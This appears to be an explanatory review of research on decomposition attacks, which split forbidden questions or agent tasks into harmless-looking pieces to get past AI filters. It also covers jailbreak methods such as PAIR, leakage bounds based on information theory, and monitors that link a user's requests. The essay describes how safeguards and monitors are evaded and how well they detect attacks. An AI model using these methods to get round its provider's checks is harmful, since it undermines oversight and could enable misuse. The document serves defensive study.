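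The choice of questions favoured decomposition, because each would trigger a filter if asked directly and, as the authors point out, PAIR has to stay close to the original question to get a clear answer. The comparison therefore shows only that filters of this type are better at catching reworded questions than partial ones, not that decomposition is the stronger method. PAIR could also act as an inferential adversary. In one of the paper's examples, it recast a question so that neither the prompt nor the reply looked dangerous, but the questioner still learned the answer.

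Unlearning did not help much, at least in the form tested. It lowered Llama's score on WMDP from .660 to .375, where guessing gives .25, but decomposition worked about as well against the unlearned model as against the original. The removal was incomplete, as the biology score fell from .819 to .442, still well above chance. The chemistry score fell only from .637 to .537, because the unlearning data covered just biology and cybersecurity. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, also fell, from .824 to .760. Glukhov and colleagues lacked the resources to search for better settings, so a more thorough removal might have leaked less, or done less damage to the rest of the model.

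Decomposition often failed because the questioner asked poor questions. In cybersecurity, it would ask for the value of a variable without including the program, and the target would reply that it saw no code. In chemistry, it sometimes just repeated the forbidden question. The authors suggest that many of the forbidden questions ask for a single fact, which can't be broken into simpler parts. They expect better reasoning models to write better sub-questions, but this wouldn't help with single facts.

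### What the questions stand for

The experiment treats the correct option itself as forbidden knowledge. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the experts who wrote WMDP did not regard its answers as explicitly dangerous. Recognising the right option among four is also much easier than carrying out a laboratory project. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the chemistry questions to assess new models, cautions that higher accuracy "does not, by itself, demonstrate operational chemical-weapons capability".

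Some answers can also be guessed. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined only 21 cybersecurity questions on which a model had regained accuracy after unlearning, and in 52% of them the correct answer was the longest of the four. Guessing is less of a problem for IIL than for a plain score, because a questioner that can guess the answer starts with a higher p_before.

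A more serious gap is that IIL compares the questioner's final belief only with its belief before it asked anything. A search engine, a textbook, or working through the sub-questions alone might have raised that belief just as much. If so, the target's answers count as a leak under the formula, but an attacker could have learned the same thing without them. Glukhov and colleagues describe IIL as capturing the marginal risk of deploying a model, but marginal risk depends on what attackers can already get elsewhere.

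Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, object that earlier experiments on decomposition used questions that leading models already answer. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions without refusing. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of tests for open models, also treats the questions as generally benign. The objection is only partly fair to Glukhov and colleagues, who selected questions that filters would block whatever the model did. But it suggests that the main obstacle in their experiment was the three cautious filters around the target model rather than the model's own refusals. Brown and colleagues also found that ten models' scores on WMDP's biology questions barely correlated with their general ability in biology (a rank correlation of 0.11, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

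### Results on newer models

To get harder questions, Brown and colleagues had a model rewrite WMDP items into more dangerous ones. They kept only questions that safety-trained models refused, weak models got wrong and several strong models agreed on. This left 50 biology questions out of 4,800 candidates. A weak model without safeguards then tried to answer them with help from a stronger model that had safeguards, using at most twelve calls per question. This design comes closer to measuring marginal risk because the weak model alone could do little better than guess.

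The gains were largest for the models that refused most. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly and 13.3% under PAIR. With decomposition, the weak model answered 45.3% correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro already answered 64.7% correctly when asked directly, and PAIR raised this to 88.0%, compared with 79.3% for decomposition. Decomposition beat PAIR on four of the seven target models. With only 50 questions, gaps of a few points mean little, but the gap for GPT-5 is far larger. The answer key is a weaker point, because it is based on agreement between models rather than on experts.

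Two further findings help explain the pattern. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the sub-questions, so about half did not look harmless enough to answer. On ordinary WMDP questions, which the target was willing to answer, decomposition did worse than asking directly, so it helps the attacker only when the target refuses the direct question. This result also makes it less likely that the questioner benefits mainly from thinking in smaller steps.

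Brown and colleagues also confirmed that single-prompt filters have trouble detecting harmful requests that are split into smaller questions. They measured how often Llama Guard 3 rated a harmful prompt as more suspicious than a harmless one, where chance is 50%. It did so 71% of the time for jailbreaks and 60% for decomposed questions. After it was trained on examples of each, the figures rose to 89% and 76%. Monitors that read many of a user's requests together did better.

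With AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, researchers can test actions instead of answers. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, gave seven agents 253 harmful office and computing tasks, first whole and then in pieces, clearing the conversation after each piece. Six of the agents, including ones running on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks. When the tasks were divided, these agents refused at least one piece in only 6% to 17% of them. They fully completed at most 2.8% of the whole tasks, but 43% to 68% of the divided ones. Apart from refusals, most failures on the divided tasks were ordinary mistakes, and GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer of these tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

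These tasks avoid the weakness of multiple choice, because most of the checks were for concrete changes, such as a new row in a database. But Kothamasu and colleagues designed every task to be divisible, so the results don't show how many real harmful tasks can be divided. The model that divided the tasks also disguised some of the pieces, so the results combine the effects of dividing and disguising. As a control, a small model without safeguards attempted the whole tasks and completed none. It did not attempt the pieces, so it is unclear how often an attacker would have needed the stronger agent to complete them.

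Glukhov and colleagues name concurrent work by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) as the closest to their own, because it showed that a weaker model without safeguards can complete some harmful tasks by passing parts of them to a stronger model with safeguards. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real case from September 2025. According to the report, a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations by posing as security testers and giving Claude tasks that each "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", until its sustained activity led to its detection.

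## Limiting what the answers reveal, and the cost

Decomposition gets past filters because they judge each answer separately. Glukhov and colleagues therefore propose to limit what all the answers reveal together, an idea they take from data privacy. Because removing names had not kept data anonymous, the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork proposed differential privacy in 2006. It limits how much one person's data may affect anything that is published. Let D and D′ be two data sets that differ only in one person's record. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set of outcomes O,

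Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O].

If ε is 0.1, adding Maria's salary to the data changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most 1.105. The procedure achieves this by adding noise, such as shifting the average salary by a small random amount. The bounds add up, so two such releases together have an ε of at most 0.2, whatever the reader already knows.

### A bound on expected leakage

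Impermissible information leakage (IIL) scores an exchange that has already taken place. A guarantee must also cover replies the model has yet to give, so Glukhov and colleagues average over them. Let q be a forbidden question and A_q the set of answers to it that the provider wants nobody to learn. Let h be one possible record of k questions and their replies. The adversary's belief in an answer a is p(a | q) beforehand and p(a | h, q) after reading the record. The expected leakage is then

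I = Σ_h Pr(h) × Σ_{a in A_q} p(a | h, q) × log[p(a | h, q) / p(a | q)].

The inner sum is the leakage from one record, and the outer sum weights each record by its probability. A (k, ε) information censorship mechanism is a procedure that alters the model's replies so that I never exceeds ε. This limit must hold for any k questions the adversary asks and any prior belief the adversary holds from a set Φ that the provider has specified.

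This formula resembles mutual information, the standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, but mutual information sums over all answers, including permitted ones. Suppose an adversary choosing among four equally likely answers becomes certain of a harmless one. The mutual information would be log 4, or about 1.39, but the expected leakage is zero. The provider has no reason to mind if someone looking for a dangerous answer comes to believe a harmless one. The definition therefore permits a mechanism that misleads people, which would be a poor way to treat honest users who ask the same thing.

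### Adding up the questions

Checking every possible set of k questions is infeasible, so Glukhov and colleagues prove a bound that starts from single questions. If a mechanism keeps the leakage from any one question below ε, then k questions leak at most

kε + D₂ + … + D_k,

where D_j measures how much the j-th reply depends on the earlier ones, given the answer the adversary wants. These terms can matter more than kε. Suppose one reply is a random number and another is Maria's salary plus that number. Neither reveals anything alone, so ε could be zero, but together they give the salary exactly. The extra terms vanish if the true answer fully determines the model's replies, or if the replies are independent once that answer is given.

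The proof also depends on an assumption missing from the definition, that the adversary's beliefs and the model's replies share one joint probability distribution. Under this assumption, the adversary's average belief after a reply, weighted by the probability of each reply, equals the belief beforehand. This equality fails when a model reliably tells the truth, because the adversary's belief in the right answer then tends to rise.

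Suppose the forbidden answer is a three-digit raffle number and each of three questions reveals one digit. A single digit raises belief in the right number from 0.001 to 0.01, which leaks 0.01 × log 10, or about 0.023. All three digits raise it to 1 and leak log 1000, or about 6.9. That is a hundred times what the theorem seems to allow, since 3ε is 0.069 and the extra terms are zero. The provider can fix this example by including in Φ the beliefs an adversary reaches along the way. The third digit leaks 2.3 to someone who already knows the other two, so ε becomes 2.3 and 3ε becomes 6.9, which matches the total leak. But the mechanism must then be strict enough for an adversary who already knows most of the answer, even when the actual adversary knows none of it.

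The theorem also assumes that all k questions are fixed in advance. But in the paper's own experiment, the questioner wrote a second set of questions after reading the replies to the first.

### Refusing at random

To show what such a mechanism could look like, Glukhov and colleagues adapt randomised response, a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. Chance decides some of the answers in these surveys, so a "yes" proves little about the person who gave it. In the version for language models, the provider chooses a set of safe replies that reveal nothing about any forbidden answer, such as an empty message. The mechanism passes on the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise sends a safe reply. If L is the largest expected leakage from any single question, then

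t = ε / L, or 1 if L is already below ε.

Suppose the worst question leaks 2 units and the provider sets ε at 0.1. Then t is 0.05, and the user gets the real answer 5% of the time. If the safe replies are useless to honest users, the model's usefulness falls to 5% of its original level. After 20 independent questions, the bound on the total leak is 20 × 0.1 = 2, as much as one unprotected answer could leak. To hold the total at 0.1 over 20 questions, the provider would have to lower ε to 0.005 and give the real answer to only one question in 400.

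Even this limits only how much the answers reveal on average. One time in 20, the adversary receives the worst answer in full, and someone who asks for it 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting it at least once. A bound on the average is therefore a weak guarantee in the high-risk cases that most need one. Differential privacy is stricter because it constrains the probability of every outcome.

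The model loses 95% of its usefulness because this mechanism applies the same t to a soup recipe as to the most dangerous question. A provider could instead set t for each question according to how much it leaks. The recipe would then always get through, and the bound would still hold. But the provider would need to know how much any question reveals about any forbidden answer, which is a harder version of the judgement that semantic filters already get wrong. Glukhov and colleagues did not test the mechanism on a model.

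### What the provider has to know

The provider must write down the forbidden questions and their answers before using any such mechanism. This is easy for a multiple-choice test but much harder for "knowledge that helps someone build a weapon", which has no definite list of answers.

The set of prior beliefs, Φ, is even harder to choose. A stranger learns almost nothing about Maria's pay from the average salary of ten people, but someone who knows the other nine salaries can calculate it exactly. If Φ includes people who lack only one piece of the information, almost any relevant fact may leak a great deal, but if Φ excludes them, the guarantee doesn't cover them. Differential privacy avoids this choice because its bound holds whatever the adversary knows. This is possible because a statistic about many people barely depends on any one of them, so a little noise hides the individual and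 leaves the statistic useful. When someone asks a language model a question, the fact to be hidden may be the one they asked for.

The provider must also limit the number of questions. A limit of 20 per account becomes 100 for a person with five accounts, and no provider can count the questions someone asks elsewhere. In an appendix to their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues point out that switching accounts takes time and money and may look suspicious. They suggest providers could make disposable accounts harder to obtain by verifying identity or payment details, as banks do. That would help a single provider, but two companies that each stay within their own bounds may still reveal twice as much between them.

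Later work approaches the same limit from the attacker's side. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, ask how many questions an attacker needs if each reply reveals at most I bits about a hidden target. They state that reaching an error rate δ always takes at least log₂(1/δ) / I questions. This can't be right for every target, because one clear reply settles a yes-or-no question with no error at all. Their bound for a target with K equally likely possibilities is sounder:

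N ≥ ((1 − δ) × log₂K − 1) / I.

An attacker trying to identify the right answer among a million possibilities, with a 1% error rate, needs at least 188 questions if each reply reveals 0.1 bits, and at least 94 if each reveals 0.2 bits. A provider that could measure the information revealed per reply could use this formula as a principled way to limit the number of questions. However, the formula doesn't reduce the leakage, and because it uses ordinary mutual information, it counts harmful and harmless knowledge the same way.

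### How far the trade-off reaches

Another mechanism might reduce usefulness less than randomised response does, so Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every mechanism. They measure an honest user's benefit as how much information a reply gives about the user's own question. If a mechanism keeps leakage per question below ε, this benefit is at most ε plus two quantities. The first is the uncertainty that would remain about the user's question if the answer to the forbidden question were known. The second is how much the reply reveals about permitted answers to the forbidden question. The bound uses whichever forbidden question and prior belief make this total smallest.

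Suppose an honest question has four equally likely answers, so the user can gain at most log 4, or 1.39. Suppose also that ε is 0.1 and that the reply reveals nothing about permitted answers.

- If the forbidden answer would settle the user's question completely, no uncertainty remains and the user can gain at most 0.1.
- If it would narrow the four answers to two, the limit is 0.1 + log 2, or 0.79.
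- If the two questions are unrelated, the limit is 0.1 + 1.39 = 1.49, which is more than the user could gain anyway.

According to the paper's abstract, these defences "inevitably incur safety-utility trade-offs", but the theorem implies a loss only where useful and harmful knowledge overlap. Under the theorem, a vaccine researcher may well lose something, but a cook need not. In practice the cook may lose something too, because a provider that can't tell their questions apart has to restrict both. Better judgement of what a question reveals could reduce the cook's loss. The theorem also counts only information, so it doesn't apply to requests to shorten a letter or tidy up a program.

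### Monitors that read requests together

The composition theorem assumes that the mechanism has no access to earlier conversations, so it must treat every question as if it followed the worst possible history. A provider that links a user's conversations could drop this assumption. In their first paper, Glukhov and colleagues mentioned user monitoring, alongside access control, as a standard way to contain risks that nobody can eliminate, but did not develop the idea. Others have since built monitors that assess many requests together. These offer no bound on leakage, but they let most honest users continue as usual.

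Researchers usually rate such monitors by their AUC ("area under the curve"). The curve plots the share of harmful cases caught against the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged as the monitor's threshold changes. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. A monitor with a high AUC can still leave reviewers with mostly false alarms to check when misuse is rare, because AUC doesn't depend on how common misuse is. If one user in 10,000 is harmful and a monitor catches 90% of harmful users but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, fewer than one in 100 of its alarms will be correct.

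The per-user monitor that Brown and colleagues tested in 2025 keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious prompts, however old, and shows them to a language model with each new request. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, adding these prompts raised the AUC on decomposed biology questions from 0.71 to 0.86. With a smaller model trained for the task, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the judge's ability to recognize a pattern seems to matter as much as its access to the prompts. False alarms were still much more common when harmful prompts were only a small part of a user's history.

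Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed a sequential monitor in the same year. After each new message in a conversation, it estimates whether the requests so far add up to a harmful goal. To test it, they built DecomposedHarm, a dataset of harmful tasks for AI agents divided into harmless-looking steps, which people checked. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, ran Chen and colleagues' monitoring prompts on a newer model, Gemma 4. Two of the prompts reached AUCs of 0.945 and 0.958 on the divided tasks, but only 0.51 and 0.59 on prompt injection.

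Pramod and colleagues argue that a monitor should judge what the agent does, since the agent's action causes the harm wherever the instruction came from. They compared 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts, which included harmless controls and cases in which the agent refused. In each harmful transcript, they marked a "harm window" that starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the overall goal. The table shows results for four monitors on Gemma 4. The timing column gives the share of harmful transcripts in which the first alarm fell inside the window, with each monitor set to raise false alarms on at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

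| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC, divided tasks | Alarm inside the window, divided tasks | AUC, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message; the agent's action | 0.90 | 33% | 0.92 |
| Whole conversation; the combined requests | 0.96 | 17% | 0.52 |
| Whole conversation; the agent's action | 0.95 | 43% | 0.99 |
| Key passages quoted by a first model; scored by a second | 0.95 | 50% | 0.99 |

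Judging actions barely weakens the monitor on divided tasks and makes it useful against injection as well. Nearly all the mistimed alarms came too early, which makes the poor timing less worrying than it looks. An early alarm can still prevent the harm, but it may interrupt someone who has done nothing wrong yet. In a related problem, most of the action-based monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts in which the agent declined the first harmful step.

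These tasks seem easier to detect than true mosaic prompting. In the top row of the table, a monitor that sees only the latest message scored 0.90, though it should be close to guessing if every step is harmless on its own. Pramod and colleagues found that in many transcripts the agent did something plainly harmful well before the final step. One model also wrote all the agents' messages and simulated their tools, and other models labelled where the harm began in the divided tasks. A false-alarm rate of 10% would be far too high for a public service.

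All these monitors follow one conversation or one account. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) link requests across accounts in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. An ordinary monitor scores each request, and the system then groups it with similar requests from all users. When enough suspicion builds up in a group, a language model reads the group's most suspicious requests together. The system noticeably delays only about 1% of traffic.

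Brown and colleagues tested the system on simulated traffic in which hacking exercises stood in for attacks. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, it caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and wrongly refused 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A monitor that saw one conversation at a time caught 75% and wrongly refused 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, the system caught 66% and the monitor 55%, and each wrongly refused about 1.5%. Real traffic contains a far higher share of harmless conversations, and they report that the system's advantage narrows as that share grows. They write that the method "helps to catch but does not solve" distributed misuse. At a 1.5% rate, a service with a million conversations a day would wrongly refuse about 15,000 of them.

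Monitoring of this kind also means that the provider compares everyone's conversations with everyone else's, which is awkward for an approach that began with privacy. It still misses what a person asks another provider or a model on their own computer, and what they already knew. It also can't link pieces that have nothing recognisable in common.
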